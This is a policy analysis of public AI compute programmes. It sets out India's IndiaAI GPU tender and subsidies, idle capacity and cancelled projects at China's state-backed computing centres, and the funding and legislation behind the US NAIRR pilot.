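The scheme is part of the IndiaAI Mission, which the Indian cabinet approved in March 2024 with a budget of ₹103.7 billion (about $1.1 billion) over five years. Compute gets ₹45.6 billion of this, according to Financial Express' *Inside India's Rs 10,372 crore AI push to reduce Silicon Valley reliance*. The first target was 10,000 GPUs. By June 2026 companies had signed up more than 45,000, but most of them are probably idle.

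### How the tender sets the price

The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) opened the first tender in August 2024. Nineteen companies applied and ten passed the technical review. Each then quoted an hourly price for every type of chip and size of server it offered. As MeitY's *Union Minister of Electronics & IT, Railways and I&B announces major initiatives* (2025) explains, the lowest bidder in each category joined first, and the others could join only by matching its price, which officials call L1. Contracts run for three years, with a possible fourth. New companies can apply every quarter if they match or undercut the L1 price.

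The rule lets one aggressive bidder set the price for everyone. First-round bidders had quoted for 18,693 GPUs, but two months later MeitY's *Democratization of AI Infrastructure* (2025) listed 14,517 on offer at L1 prices, presumably because some companies would not match the lowest bid, at least at first.

It also produces some odd prices, because each category has its own lowest bidder. In March 2026 a server with eight Nvidia H100 chips cost ₹1,224 an hour, according to IndiaAI's *Ready Reckoner for Compute Users*, while one with eight of the newer H200 cost ₹1,125. Four H200s cost ₹1,020, so the other four added only ₹105. These prices probably depend more on how much one company wanted to win a category than on what the chips cost to run.

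In the fourth round, in 2026, the lowest bid for Nvidia's B200 fell from ₹323 to ₹290.70 an hour. Some bidders doubted such prices could last, according to Telecomlive's *Nvidia B200 GPU prices fall 10% in IndiaAI tender* (2026). Bidders had also complained of rising costs and short contracts.

The government pays up to 40% of an approved user's compute costs. The table shows the effect of the full subsidy on prices per GPU-hour:

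| Chip | Tender price | After full subsidy | Market price |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nvidia A100 (80 GB) | ₹136 | ₹82 | ₹325–363 |
| Nvidia H100, in sets of eight | ₹153 | ₹92 | ₹480 (January 2025, single chip) |
| Nvidia B200 | ₹291 | ₹174 | – |
| Average for the scheme | About ₹115 | About ₹65 | About ₹195 |

The A100 market price comes from the Centre for Society and Policy (2026), a research centre at the Indian Institute of Science, and reflects the list prices of international cloud companies. The last market price follows from the government's statement, in Construction World's *India Data Centre Capacity Expands to 1500 MW*, that ₹65 is about a third of the global average. The ₹65 average includes cheap chips of little use for training large models, so a company building such a model should expect to pay ₹92 or more.

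Market prices are the weakest part of these comparisons. In a January 2025 table, MeitY claimed an 88% discount on a set of eight H100s, based on a market price of ₹11,208 an hour. It listed the market price of a single H100 as ₹480 in the same table. At that rate, eight would cost ₹3,840 and the discount would be 65%. The research firm Rhodium Group, quoted by Financial Express, says the scheme's prices are less than 40% below the market rate.

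### A bill for 100,000 GPU-hours

A start-up that wants 100,000 GPU-hours on H100s, enough to keep 64 chips busy for 65 days, registers on the government's portal and submits a project proposal with an estimated bill. A committee must review the request, because only unsubsidised requests within a 5,000-hour limit can skip this step. The committee judges the project's clarity, national importance and social value, and the team's experience. Applications close on the 25th of each month, results appear around the 10th of the next, and the start-up then has 30 days to begin.

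At ₹153 an hour, 100,000 GPU-hours cost ₹15.3 million. With the full 40% subsidy, the government pays ₹6.1 million and the start-up pays the provider ₹9.2 million, or about $100,000. Storage and network charges are extra.

At the 2025 market price of ₹480 an hour, the same hours would have cost ₹48 million, so the tender saves the start-up ₹32.7 million and the subsidy saves it another ₹6.1 million. Even if the market price had halved since then, the tender would save the start-up more than the subsidy does. Most of the saving therefore comes from the companies' low prices, which cost the treasury nothing.

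The start-up's share is still a lot of money. To register as an established start-up, a company needs annual revenue of ₹5 million or funding of ₹10 million, among other things, according to IndiaAI. A company with the minimum funding would spend 92% of it on this share.

India had approved 9.3 million subsidised GPU-hours for 237 projects by August 2026, about 17 months after the portal opened. In Britain, where GPU time is free, start-ups requested 67 million hours in three months. Requests are not the same as approvals, but the gap suggests that even a heavily reduced price deters many users.

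### Who received the time

Of the 190 projects approved by March 2026, 78 came from government, the largest group, 76 from start-ups and small firms, and 27 from academics and researchers, according to IANS's *IndiaAI Mission onboards 38000 GPUs, 190 projects approved* (2026).

Companies that the government chose to build Indian foundation models (large general-purpose models that others can adapt) get far more. The first, Sarvam AI, received 4,000 GPUs for six months (Aryan, 2025, *India likely to possess 46K graphics processing units in a fortnight*). Another 3,000 went to Bhashini, the ministry's translation service. The government added Soket, Gnani AI and Gan AI in May 2025, and by August 2026 it had picked 20 proposals, 12 for large multimodal models and eight for small language models.

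Sarvam's allocation alone comes to 17.5 million GPU-hours, nearly twice the official total of 9.3 million for all 237 projects. The subsidy is also too large for that total. A May 2026 copy of IndiaAI's *Number of Our Users* puts the subsidy allocated so far at ₹13.3 billion, which would be more than ₹1,400 per official GPU-hour, nine times the full hourly price of an H100. The official hours almost certainly leave out the model builders, who must be getting most of the subsidy. Mint's *After startups, Centre to subsidize AI chips for government bodies* reports that the mission has committed ₹21.9 billion in GPU subsidies and cash grants to 12 start-ups.

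The programme has produced models, though some are smaller than planned. Sarvam, which the government chose to build a model with 120 billion parameters, has released models with 30 billion and 105 billion. Soket also set out to build a 120-billion-parameter model, but its EKA-1, unveiled in November 2026, has 26 billion. ZenteiQ, another company in the programme, trained its two models on Google's own chips in Google's cloud, which does little to further the policy's aim of reducing dependence on American firms.

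Experts disagree about whether to concentrate the hours like this. In Singh's *India's AI compute race*, Hari Balaji of the consultancy EY India argues for giving them to a few strong players, because scale matters so much in frontier models. Omprakash Subbarao, who runs a research company at the Indian Institute of Science, worries that institutions good at writing proposals will crowd out the rest. He would start with easy access for researchers working on Indian languages and AI safety. Balaji's argument is strongest for companies that train large models, but many Indian start-ups only adapt existing ones.

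### Why so many chips stand idle

Officials count a GPU as "onboarded" once a company has agreed to supply it, which may be long before it is installed. At one point in 2025, companies had installed about 17,300 GPUs, and Jio Platforms and CtrlS, two of the ten first-round winners, had installed none, according to Inc42's *Over 17K GPUs Installed Under IndiaAI Mission*. E2E Networks said it had made all its GPUs available on the first day while others waited for purchase orders. Waiting was sensible because the scheme pays nothing for idle GPUs. By January 2026, nearly 25,000 of the 38,000 onboarded GPUs were operational.

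Estimates of actual use are much lower. The Takshashila Institution's *Democratising Compute in India* (2026) counted 15,114 GPUs in use in February, about 40% of those onboarded. A month later, Telecomlive's *Underused GPUs raise questions about IndiaAI capacity build-out* (2026) put the share at a fifth, and Rhodium's estimate in October was about the same. The estimates may measure different things, since a user can be allocated GPUs without running anything on them.

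Telecomlive blamed slow deployment, slow allocation and users' lack of money. Rhodium stresses weak demand, because India's big IT companies prefer global clouds, few start-ups train their own models, and Indian AI start-ups raised just $1.3 billion last year. Both are probably right. Faster approvals would let the start-up in the example begin sooner, but it would still have to find ₹9.2 million.

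Idle chips are a serious problem for the providers. The H100 price of ₹153 per GPU-hour is about $1.70, roughly what a GPU-hour on Isambard-AI costs its public owner if the machine is never idle. The chips and local costs differ between the two, but a provider that rented out only a fifth of its GPU-hours at that price would probably lose a lot of money.

### Paying for hours that nobody uses

In October 2026 officials described two changes meant to help the providers. Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026) reports that companies may sell their GPU time to customers anywhere in the world at commercial rates. One official told the newspaper, "There is not enough uptake of GPUs in India right now." In a new round for 10,000 GPUs, the government will buy five years of computing time from the winning bidders and pass it on to users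 as they apply.

The second change turns a subsidy into an advance purchase. Suppose that the government buys every hour at ₹168, one of the example prices the officials gave, and that users still pay 60% of the price. The 438 million hours would cost ₹74 billion. The table shows the government's cost after users have paid:

| Share of hours used | Old method | New method |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | ₹29 billion | ₹29 billion |
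| 50% | ₹15 billion | ₹52 billion |
| 20% | ₹6 billion | ₹65 billion |

At the current rate of use, the new method could cost the government 11 times as much as the old one. The government would pay the extra to persuade companies to invest, and the higher cost also gives it a reason to approve users faster. But a ₹74 billion purchase would far exceed the mission's entire compute budget, so the government will probably have to buy cheaper chips or fewer hours. At ₹57 an hour, the other price the officials mentioned, the purchase would cost ₹25 billion.

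The mission's spending and budgets for 2024–25 to 2026–27 add up to less than a fifth of the approved five-year total. According to Financial Express, it spent only ₹193 million in the 2024–25 financial year. The government then cut the next year's budget from ₹20 billion to ₹8 billion, and set aside ₹10 billion for 2026–27. Low use has kept spending down. If all 45,000 GPUs were busy, the subsidy would cost about ₹17 billion a year.

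Ministers have talked about a second phase, but there is no sign they have funded one. In February 2026 the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, promised 20,000 more GPUs under an "AI Mission 2.0", according to ServerNews' *Власти Индии закупят ещё 20 тыс. ускорителей NVIDIA для ускорения развития ИИ*. The mission's then chief executive, Abhishek Singh, expected about 100,000 GPUs by the end of the year. In July an official told Mint that the second phase would have to wait until the mission had used most of the first phase's money.

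The government is also looking for more users within government. In June MeitY asked all ministries how many GPUs they would need. It has also ordered its own machine of about 1.1 exaFLOPS for a government data centre in Delhi. If that figure refers to the low-precision arithmetic used in AI, the machine will be about a twentieth as powerful as Isambard-AI.

### Ethics rules and the safety institute

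Neither the published eligibility tests nor the committee's four criteria include a safety condition for ordinary users. The portal's other protections, such as multi-factor authentication, access controls and regular audits, concern security.

Companies that apply to build foundation models face slightly more requirements. MeitY assesses them on seven criteria, including the team's ability, the budget and "ethical compliance", which means obeying India's data protection and information technology laws and having a plan to reduce bias. None of the criteria requires tests for dangerous abilities during training or before release.

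MeitY announced the IndiaAI Safety Institute in January 2025, the same day as the first tender results. Its job is to work with universities, companies and ministries on AI safety and to develop research suited to Indian languages and society. It can invite recipients of subsidised time to take part in that work. The announcement gives it no power to demand access to their models, require tests or stop a subsidy. The first eight projects under the mission's safety programme deal mostly with bias, privacy, explanation and auditing, and a second call added tools for stress-testing.

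That programme has a budget of ₹205 million, 0.2% of the mission's total. At the tender price, this would buy 1.3 million H100-hours, less than a tenth of what Sarvam received. In October 2026, Vaishnaw promised a consultation paper on AI regulation in November, covering safety, cybersecurity and deepfakes, according to Financial Express' *Regulations, risks, and open source*.

The government could already add safety conditions for the model builders, because it releases their grants and compute credits as they reach agreed milestones, and one milestone could be a safety test. It has less influence over ordinary users. A start-up that refused a condition would lose a subsidy of at most ₹61 an hour on an H100, and could still rent the same chip from the provider at a commercial rate.

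## China's public computing centres: idle capacity and cancelled projects

Chinese local governments backed thousands of computing centres themselves, so much of the loss from idle machines falls on the public, whereas in India it falls on the companies that own the chips. By mid-2025 the glut of capacity was serious enough for Beijing to step in, according to a Reuters investigation carried by Malay Mail (2025). A year later, many older centres still had spare capacity, even though the big Chinese cloud companies could not get enough advanced chips.

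### East Data, West Computing

The national plan, "East Data, West Computing", places data centres in inland provinces with cheap electricity to serve customers in the richer east. *算力风暴* (Wen and Wang, 2025) traces it to a policy document of May 2021. The government launched the programme in 2022, and it now has eight hub regions containing ten clusters of data centres (Science and Technology Daily, *Progress in Integrated Computing Network Construction*, 2026). Some hubs are in the east because work that needs an instant response has to be done near its users.

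Hohhot, the capital of Inner Mongolia, is one of the western cities that have done well. Lian (2026) reports that its electricity is among the cheapest in the country and that its data centres get more than 86% of their power from renewable sources. The city has about 125,000 petaFLOPS of computing capacity, equivalent to roughly 400,000 Nvidia A100s. The A100, a 2020 chip, delivers about 0.3 petaFLOPS in the arithmetic that Chinese statistics normally use.

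Beijing planned where the centres would go, and local governments and state companies did much of the building. Wen and Wang describe how local-government investment companies, which traditionally build roads and other city infrastructure, moved into computing to help the regional economy and to find new business. The three state telecom companies are building nationwide networks of centres. CAICT's *人工智能算力基础设施赋能研究报告* (2025), from a think tank attached to the industry ministry, reports that China Mobile had opened 13 regional AI centres and was running two clusters on the scale of 10,000 chips, in Hohhot and Harbin. AIwire (2025) reports that many of the firms and investors in the boom knew little about AI and wanted subsidies, cheap power or state loans, but it is unclear how much the state lent.

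Reuters reviewed government procurement documents and found 2.4 billion yuan of state investment in computing centres in 2023 and 24.7 billion (about $3.4 billion) in 2024. Another 12.4 billion followed in roughly the first half of 2025, mostly in Xinjiang, in the far west.

### How idle are the centres?

The estimates range from under 5% to under 60%, partly because they measure different things:

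| Estimate | What it covers | Who made it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Under 5% | Ordinary processors in privately held servers, 2024 | State Information Centre, a government research body |
| 20–30% | Data centres, 2025 | Four unnamed sources who spoke to Reuters |
| Under 60% | AI centres nationwide, 2026 | Xia Lixue, chief executive of Infinigence |
| Under 20% | Chips that a typical customer has rented for one application, 2026 | Fang Lei, chairman of DataCanvas |

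The lowest figure, from The Star's *Tech war* (2024), is of little use for judging public AI centres because it covers neither AI chips nor public machines. Reuters' figure is the most relevant to the boom, but outsiders cannot check how its sources arrived at it. The two 2026 figures come from interviews in Wang and Yang's *从一度电到“一度算力” 寻找智能时代的计量标尺* (2026). Both interviewees have a commercial interest in the subject, since Infinigence makes software that pools scattered chips and DataCanvas charges customers for the computing they consume instead of the time they rent.

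Both their figures may well be right. In Yicai Global's *China's Computing Power Sector Faces Resource Mismatch, Experts Say*, Zheng Zheng, an executive at a Shanghai network company, distinguishes three rates: the share of chips installed in racks, the share allocated to customers, and the share doing productive work. If customers have rented 60 of every 100 chips and use each a fifth of the time, the 100 chips do as much work as 12 in constant use. Fang compares customers' use of rented chips to renting a car for a month and driving it for two or three days. He says companies that build foundation models keep their chips much busier.

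Some public centres are heavily used. CAICT reports that the one in Ningbo, on the east coast, has kept its use above 80% since opening in January 2023, and that one in Lichuan, a small inland city, filled more than 80% of its capacity within three months. CAICT presents these as models for other centres, so they are unlikely to be typical. In the same report, it says that centres led by local governments and state companies have the most room to improve.

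Reuters found 11 cancelled projects in 2023 and more than 100 in the 18 months to July 2025, about six times as many per year. But state investment grew tenfold between 2023 and 2024, so some of the rise may reflect a larger number of projects. The 100 cancellations are also few compared with the 7,000 or more computing centres that the industry ministry had licensed by then. Cancelling a project before buying the chips is often cheaper than going ahead with it.

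### Why local governments built too much

Government targets were one cause of the idle capacity. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) set yearly national targets for 2023 to 2025 in its *Action Plan for the High-Quality Development of Computing Power Infrastructure*, and provinces and cities set their own. Chongqing municipal government's *重庆市建设新型能源算力枢纽实施方案* (2026), for example, aims for 100,000 petaFLOPS of AI computing by 2027. Officials can meet a target like this by installing chips, whether or not anyone uses them. Chongqing also has a target for usage, which is for more than 10,000 companies to be using computing power. CAICT describes the earlier practice as putting construction first and operation second. A project manager at a server supplier told Reuters that builders had assumed the government and state-owned firms would be their customers.

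Many of the centres also had the wrong chips, or too few in one place. CAICT says that training a large foundation model takes a cluster of around 10,000 high-end chips. A local centre of 100 petaFLOPS is equivalent to about 320 A100s. It can adapt an existing model or run a finished one, but it can't compete for the big training jobs. American export limits also pushed centres towards a mix of Nvidia and Chinese chips, which need different software and are hard to combine.

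Distance was a problem too. The plan called for network delays of no more than 20 milliseconds by 2025, and the project manager told Reuters that many western centres had missed this target. CAICT puts the acceptable delay at about 50 milliseconds for text chat and customer service and 200 for generating images and video, so a 20-millisecond network delay matters much more for chat than for images and video. Wang and Yang report that by March 2026 every province had a link to the hubs within the 20-millisecond limit. The cost of moving data remains. Tang Daosheng, who runs Tencent's cloud business, told Wang and Yang that computing in the north is a wasteful way to work on data stored in the south.

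Demand for computing has been shifting from training models on large clusters to running finished models. A researcher at China Telecom expects running models to make up 80% of the country's AI computing market by 2029, according to Global Times' *China's share of global computing capacity likely to reach 30% by 2030* (2026). Jimmy Goodrich, an adviser to the RAND Corporation, told AIwire's source that inexperienced companies and local governments had built facilities that did not suit current needs.

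### Who pays for an idle centre

It matters whether a government pays for building computing centres or for using them, because a centre can need high utilisation to cover its costs. Data Center Knowledge's *China's Hectic AI Rollout Has Left Data Centers Idling* cites an estimate that an AI centre with 1,250 servers costs up to 1 billion yuan a year, mostly for power and depreciation. At eight chips per server, it could sell 87.6 million GPU-hours a year. If it charged 15 yuan per GPU-hour and its costs stayed the same however busy it was (in reality, idle chips use less electricity), it would have to rent out 76% of those hours to cover the full 1 billion yuan.

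The table compares a city that owns the centre with one that leaves ownership to a company and pays 30% of users' bills. Figures are in millions of yuan a year.

| Hours rented | City that owns the centre | City that pays 30% of bills | Company that owns the centre |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | +183 | −355 | +183 |
| 60% | −212 | −237 | −212 |
| 25% | −672 | −99 | −672 |

At 25% utilisation, around the middle of Reuters' range, a city that owns its centre loses almost seven times as much as one that only subsidises use. At 90%, the owner makes a profit, while the other city pays its largest subsidy. Owning the centre is therefore the better deal for a government that can predict demand, but local officials trying to meet a petaFLOPS target were badly placed to do that.

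A city can also both own a centre and subsidise its users. But if the subsidy brings in no new customers, a city with a quarter-full centre loses the 99 million as well as the 672 million.

### Reviews, a resale network and vouchers

The central government saw the problem fairly early. Its July 2024 plan for greener data centres (*数据中心绿色低碳发展专项行动计划*) set a national target of filling 60% of rack space by the end of 2025. It also said that cities whose existing centres were less than half full after a year in service should "in principle" plan no new large ones. This restriction was sensible, but it was based on how full the racks were, and servers in a full rack can still be idle.

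In 2025 the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state planning body, reviewed the sector nationwide, tightened scrutiny of projects planned after 20 March, and banned local governments from taking part in small computing projects. A person familiar with the review told Reuters that new projects would need a contract with a buyer of computing power and a minimum level of use. The contract requirement resembles the EU's advance purchase, except that the builder has to find the customer. It is a good test of demand if the buyer is a private company spending its own money, but a contract with another local state firm only moves the risk from one public balance sheet to another.

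The government is building a national network to resell existing computing capacity. Under the Chinese government's *算力互联互通行动计划*, national, regional and industry platforms were to be in place by 2026, with standard connections between most public computing by 2028. According to the Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization's *关于组织开展国家算力互联互通行业节点建设的通知* (2026), a national node, which is already running, assigns each centre's capacity a unique code, and regional and industry platforms list that capacity through the same interface and trade it under the same rules. Customers should eventually be able to request an amount of computing without knowing which chips will provide it. MIIT has been working with the three telecom companies on the links.

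Science and Technology Daily reports that the national monitoring and scheduling platform is now connected to about 70% of China's AI computing, which should give the central government a wide view of machines it does not own. Connection does not guarantee sales, though. CAICT reports that the city platform in Wuxi, near Shanghai, had gathered 3,555 petaFLOPS from 20 centres and done 24 million yuan of business with 17 companies. DataCanvas charges 18 yuan for roughly an A100-hour. At that price, 24 million yuan buys about five days of the platform's full capacity. Even if Wuxi charged a quarter as much, it would buy less than three weeks.

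Vouchers support demand, much like India's subsidy. The local government pays part of a user's bill. Under Jiangxi Development and Reform Commission rules that took effect in August 2026, the province's planning and industry departments approve claims and publish the results before paying, and they can recover money from anyone who cheats. Shanghai's 2026 scheme covers rented computing, the use of other companies' models, and training data (Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization, *关于组织2026年度上海市“模塑申城”工程相关补贴申报工作的通知*, 2026).

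For compute vouchers, Shanghai and Beijing both require the supplier to be unaffiliated with the user. Under the Beijing Municipal Bureau of Economy and Information Technology's *算力券政策申报说明*, the two may not have a shareholding relationship, directors or managers in common, or a profit-sharing agreement. Without such a rule, a company could rent chips from its own subsidiary and bill the city. The rule doesn't stop users from spending vouchers at a centre the city owns.

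Beijing has four routes to a voucher. One requires a computing contract of at least 20 million yuan, which rules out most start-ups. Another is for models and agents newly registered with the authorities since the start of 2026. This registration requirement is the closest these schemes come to a safety condition. But CAICT describes safety at Chinese computing centres mostly in terms of clean training text, acceptable output and network security, so dangerous abilities are probably a minor concern.

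Voucher budgets are small next to the capacity they are meant to fill, and far too small to rescue the centres. Hohhot sets aside 50 million yuan a year for computing vouchers, which at DataCanvas's price would rent all of the city's capacity for about seven hours. Vouchers cover only part of each bill, so they would support more hours than that, but still a tiny fraction of a year. Some local governments also continue to favour builders. In Chongqing, Yuzhong District government's *渝中区促进算力经济高质量发展若干政策（试行）* (2025) offers up to 2 million yuan to a company that builds capacity and up to 1 million to one that uses it. Vouchers can help a small firm get started, and Trivium China's *MIIT launches campaign to get cheap computing power to SMEs* (2026) reports that MIIT launched a campaign in April 2026 to bring smaller companies cheap computing by the end of 2028.

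### Shortage and surplus in 2026

Rising demand has done more than any of these policies to reduce idle capacity. AI agents work through long tasks on their own and use many more tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes, than chatbots do. An executive at Infinigence says the average exchange with a model grew from a few hundred Chinese characters in the early chatbots to more than 50,000 tokens this year, according to The Business Times' *The AI token takeover in China*. China's daily token use passed 140 trillion in March, over 1,000 times the level two years before. Prices are better evidence of the need for hardware than token counts, which overstate it because newer models and software get more tokens out of each chip. Tencent Cloud raised its charges for core models by more than 430% in March, and Alibaba Cloud announced rises of 5% to 34% for some AI computing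 services.

Tencent spent less than planned in 2025 because it could not get enough GPUs, and Tang said in June 2026 that no chip supplier he dealt with could meet demand. China's AI computing capacity had nonetheless grown 2.5-fold in the year to March.

However, Liang (2026), in *China faces AI compute divide as advanced capacity falls short*, found in July that some low- and mid-grade capacity was still underused because of incompatible software, poor matching of supply to demand and weak scheduling. In late November a Tencent executive told a Shanghai conference that demand was growing three times faster than supply, while Zheng said there that surplus and shortage exist at once. He blamed mismatches in chip type, location and timing, and said chips sit idle at night because there are no cheaper off-peak prices to attract work.

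Still, the older centres' prospects have probably improved. Running a trained model depends more on memory and fast connections than on calculating speed, and it needs smaller clusters than training, so Chinese chips and mid-sized centres have a better chance of finding customers. Long-distance links have also become much cheaper. Fang says that a year's lease of a fast line between Jinan and Beijing has fallen from perhaps over a million yuan to 200,000–300,000 in two years. Xinhua's *China races to industrialize computing power with token factory, consumer token plans* reports that China Telecom and China Mobile now sell monthly token packages to consumers from 9.9 yuan.

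Construction is speeding up. The NDRC expects about 4 trillion yuan of new investment in the computing network between 2026 and 2030, according to Wallstreetcn's *Insights into China's AI Development from Three Consecutive NDRC Press Conferences* (2026). That averages 800 billion a year, more than 30 times the state investment that Reuters found for 2024, though the new figure surely covers far more than local governments' centres. The NDRC says market forces will play the decisive role, according to Zhang's *China to accelerate construction of computing power network* (2026). If private companies put up most of the money, they will also carry most of the risk that demand falls short, but the public will carry it if the money comes from local state companies again. Hohhot plans to more than triple its capacity to 400,000 petaFLOPS by the end of the year, and Lian lists the use of its current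 capacity among the things the city still has to improve.

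## American research compute: the federal pilot, Empire AI and CalCompute

The United States has far more AI computing power than any other country, but companies own most of it, and the public programmes for researchers are small. The main federal programme, the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), began as a pilot in January 2024. It matches researchers with computing time that federal agencies and companies contribute, and owns no machines itself. New York and its universities have bought their own machines through a project called Empire AI. California passed a law in 2025 to plan a public computing cluster called CalCompute, but the law provided no funding.

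### How the pilot works

In 2020 Congress ordered a study of a national AI resource. The study's task force recommended in January 2023 that the government spend $2.6 billion over six years. Later that year President Biden, in his executive order on AI, directed the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of the basic research at American universities, to start a pilot. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the pilot continued, according to FedScoop's *Senators take another swing at bill to codify federal AI resource*.

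Federal agencies offer time on supercomputers they already have, including several that NSF funds. Companies give cloud credits, software, access to their models, or time on their chips. At the launch, Nvidia pledged $30 million in computing and software, and Microsoft pledged $20 million in cloud credits. The number of contributors has grown slightly. The University of Arizona's *NAIRR Pilot Meeting 2025* (2025) counted 12 federal agencies and 26 other partners working with NSF, and NSF later reported 14 agencies and 28 partners.

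Researchers apply to the pilot with a short description of their project and the kind of resource it needs. If reviewers approve, the pilot gives them time on a suitable machine or cloud service, usually for up to a year, but no cash. Part of the pilot handles sensitive data such as health records, and another part serves teachers and their classes.

*Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) reports that the pilot connected about 900 research teams and educators with AI resources in its first two and a half years. That is around 360 a year, roughly twice the rate at which India has approved projects for its subsidised GPUs.

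It is harder to say how many researchers the pilot has turned away, because NSF's announcement lists the projects it supported but not the requests it refused. NSF says the pilot has shown "both the demand for and the impact of" a national approach. A total would be hard to calculate anyway, because contributors measure cloud credits in dollars and supercomputer time in hours. Congress gave NAIRR $30 million for the 2026 financial year. At Isambard-AI's full cost of about $1.70 per GPU-hour, this would buy roughly 17.6 million GPU-hours if NSF spent it all on computing, while British start-ups asked for almost four times as many in three months.

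### What donated time costs the programme

Each company decides what to give, for how long and sometimes for which subjects. OpenAI first offered up to $1 million in credits for research on safety, evaluations and the effects of AI on society, plus a smaller sum for teaching and applied research. Anthropic offered up to ten researchers working on climate change access to its models. Both offers were useful, but a programme built from such offers reflects its donors' interests as well as the public's.

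Donors also have good reasons to cut back when researchers most need compute. Giving away spare capacity costs a company little, but when paying customers are queuing for chips, every donated hour means a lost sale. Universities find it hardest to buy time themselves during these same shortages.

Another worry is that researchers who study the risks of a company's products may depend on that company for computing credits. Brandi Geurkink, who runs the Coalition for Independent Technology Research, told Tech Brew (2025) that government-funded computing helps researchers stay independent. Her argument applies fully to machines that the government pays for, but only partly to the pilot, which includes company contributions. A company that disliked a project would probably not intervene in it, but it could decline to renew its contribution, and nobody outside would know why.

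The publicly owned share may grow. The Texas Advanced Computing Center (TACC) in Austin is building a large national facility for NSF, and TACC's director says it will provide computing NAIRR users need. NSF requested $81 million to continue building it in the 2027 financial year, almost three times what Congress gave NAIRR for 2026.

### Living from one budget to the next

The pilot was due to expire in January 2026 (Government Executive, 2026), but Congress kept it going. For the 2026 financial year, which began in October 2025, the House committee proposed $25 million (Council of Graduate Schools, *House Appropriations CJS FY 2026 Bill Summary*, 2025) and the Senate committee proposed $30 million. The final bill included $30 million, according to a University of Colorado summary. This funding is firm, but it lasts for one year and equals about 7% of the yearly average that the task force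 recommended.

The programme is vulnerable to cuts in NSF's budget. The president had asked Congress to cut that budget by 57%, but the same bill gave NSF $8.75 billion, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee. NSF's *FY 2027 Budget Request to Congress* (2026) again seeks a deep cut, to $3.96 billion in ordinary funding. It would reduce spending on AI from $965 million in 2025 to $655 million, but says NSF will move NAIRR beyond the pilot stage. The House committee's bill would give NSF $7 billion, according to COSSA's *FY 2027 House CJS Appropriations Analysis* (2026), written for an association of social scientists.

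In early December 2026, two months into the financial year, Congress had still not settled the 2027 budget. The Ritz Herald's *Congress Clears Major Energy Permitting Overhaul as Shutdown Talks Continue* (2026) reports that current funding expires after 11 December and that negotiators are discussing a stopgap until late March. Under a stopgap, agencies can usually keep spending at the previous year's rate but cannot start new activities, so NAIRR would continue but could hardly grow.

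NSF has nonetheless started to build something more lasting. In September 2026 it gave the San Diego Supercomputer Center $35 million over five years to run a NAIRR Operations Center with TACC. The centre will build a single national portal, coordinate the agencies and companies that contribute resources, and train users. This should make the programme much easier to use, since researchers now face many machines with different rules. But the award pays for staff and services, not GPUs. It averages $7 million a year, almost a quarter of the 2026 appropriation if NSF takes it from that money.

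### The bills in Congress

American federal programmes normally need an authorisation law, which sets up the programme and its rules, and a yearly appropriations law, which supplies the money. NAIRR has had appropriations without an authorisation of its own. The CREATE AI Act would provide one, and both chambers have versions of it. The table compares the U.S. Senate's *CREATE AI Act* (2026) with the House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 2385* (2026).

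| | Senate bill | House bill |
| --- | --- | --- |
| When NSF must set up NAIRR | Within a year | Only if its director judges the pilot successful |
| Who runs it | A new NSF office, which may delegate tasks | NSF may choose an outside organisation by competition |
| Who can use it | US researchers, educators and students, federal staff who need it, and small firms with federal funding | Largely the same |
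| Fees | Allowed, with a free tier | Allowed, with a free tier |
| Money authorised | None | None |
| Progress | Introduced in April 2026 and sent to committee | Passed by committee 29–0, but no vote by the full House as of mid-September |

The House version is weaker than the Senate version because it sets no test of success for the pilot, so a director who disliked the programme could decide that the pilot had not succeeded. The Senate version does not give the director this choice. The House version also defines the pilot by reference to Biden's revoked order.

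The sponsors give two main reasons for a law. Senator Todd Young, a Republican, says the United States cannot let China take the lead in AI. Senator Cory Booker, a Democrat, says research should not depend on a few large companies. The supporters include the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade group for big technology companies, whose members would benefit because a permanent NAIRR would train their future staff and customers.

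The most serious objection is to this dependence on companies. In 2021 two research groups, the AI Now Institute and Data & Society, argued that a national resource built on commercial clouds would strengthen the companies it was supposed to balance. Davies and Vipra object to cloud vouchers on similar grounds. Neither bill addresses this objection, because both rely on in-kind contributions and neither requires NSF to own any machines.

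NSF has run the NAIRR pilot for almost three years without a law authorising it, and has just signed a five-year award. A law would stop a future director or president from simply deciding to close NAIRR, which matters for a programme that has already outlasted the order that created it. But Congress could still appropriate no money for it, and NSF might then have to meet its legal duty with money from other research grants. The Senate bill offers a small protection by letting NSF keep the fees it collects and spend them without further approval. Much of that money would probably come from users' other federal grants, though, so it would add little to total research spending.

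The bill's most immediate problem is the package it belongs to. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that this package of 11 House bills on AI, led by Representative Jay Obernolte, could become a single bill in December. The draft behind the package would also override state laws on how companies build AI models, initially for three years. This is by far the draft's most disputed part, and the NAIRR bill, which the committee approved unanimously, could fail along with it.

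In late November Obernolte still hoped to pass the package before the new Congress meets on 3 January, according to the Russian newspaper Vedomosti. Any bill not passed by then lapses. The Democrats will then control both chambers, and the shape of their AI policy is still unclear, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The CREATE AI Act has sponsors in both parties, so someone will probably introduce it again.

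### Where safety research ranks

The pilot's first call for projects, in early 2024, asked for research on "safe, secure and trustworthy AI", which included testing models, understanding how they work and protecting them from attack. Later calls opened the pilot to health, the environment and many other fields.

By September 2026 the programme had four stated goals: speeding up AI research and discoveries that use AI, training the workforce, increasing the use of public and private resources, and finally advancing "AI interpretability, security and trust". An official at the San Diego centre says its work fits the Genesis Mission, the White House's plan for using AI to speed up science. NSF's case for NAIRR in the 2027 budget request mentions innovation, discovery and training, but not safety.

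The order of a list is weak evidence of how NSF allocates the time, and the agency still plans to fund research on interpretability and control through other programmes. But the change of emphasis is clear, and the bills would not reverse it. The Senate sponsors said in *Young, Colleagues Introduce Bill to Advance AI Innovation, Reliability for Americans* (2026) that their legislation would also focus on safety and reliability, but the bill gives NAIRR only two purposes, advancing research and developing skills. The House bill goes slightly further, with safety training for new users and a review of NAIRR's resources for safety and other concerns. Neither bill reserves time for safety research, whereas the UK guarantees a share to its AI Security Institute.

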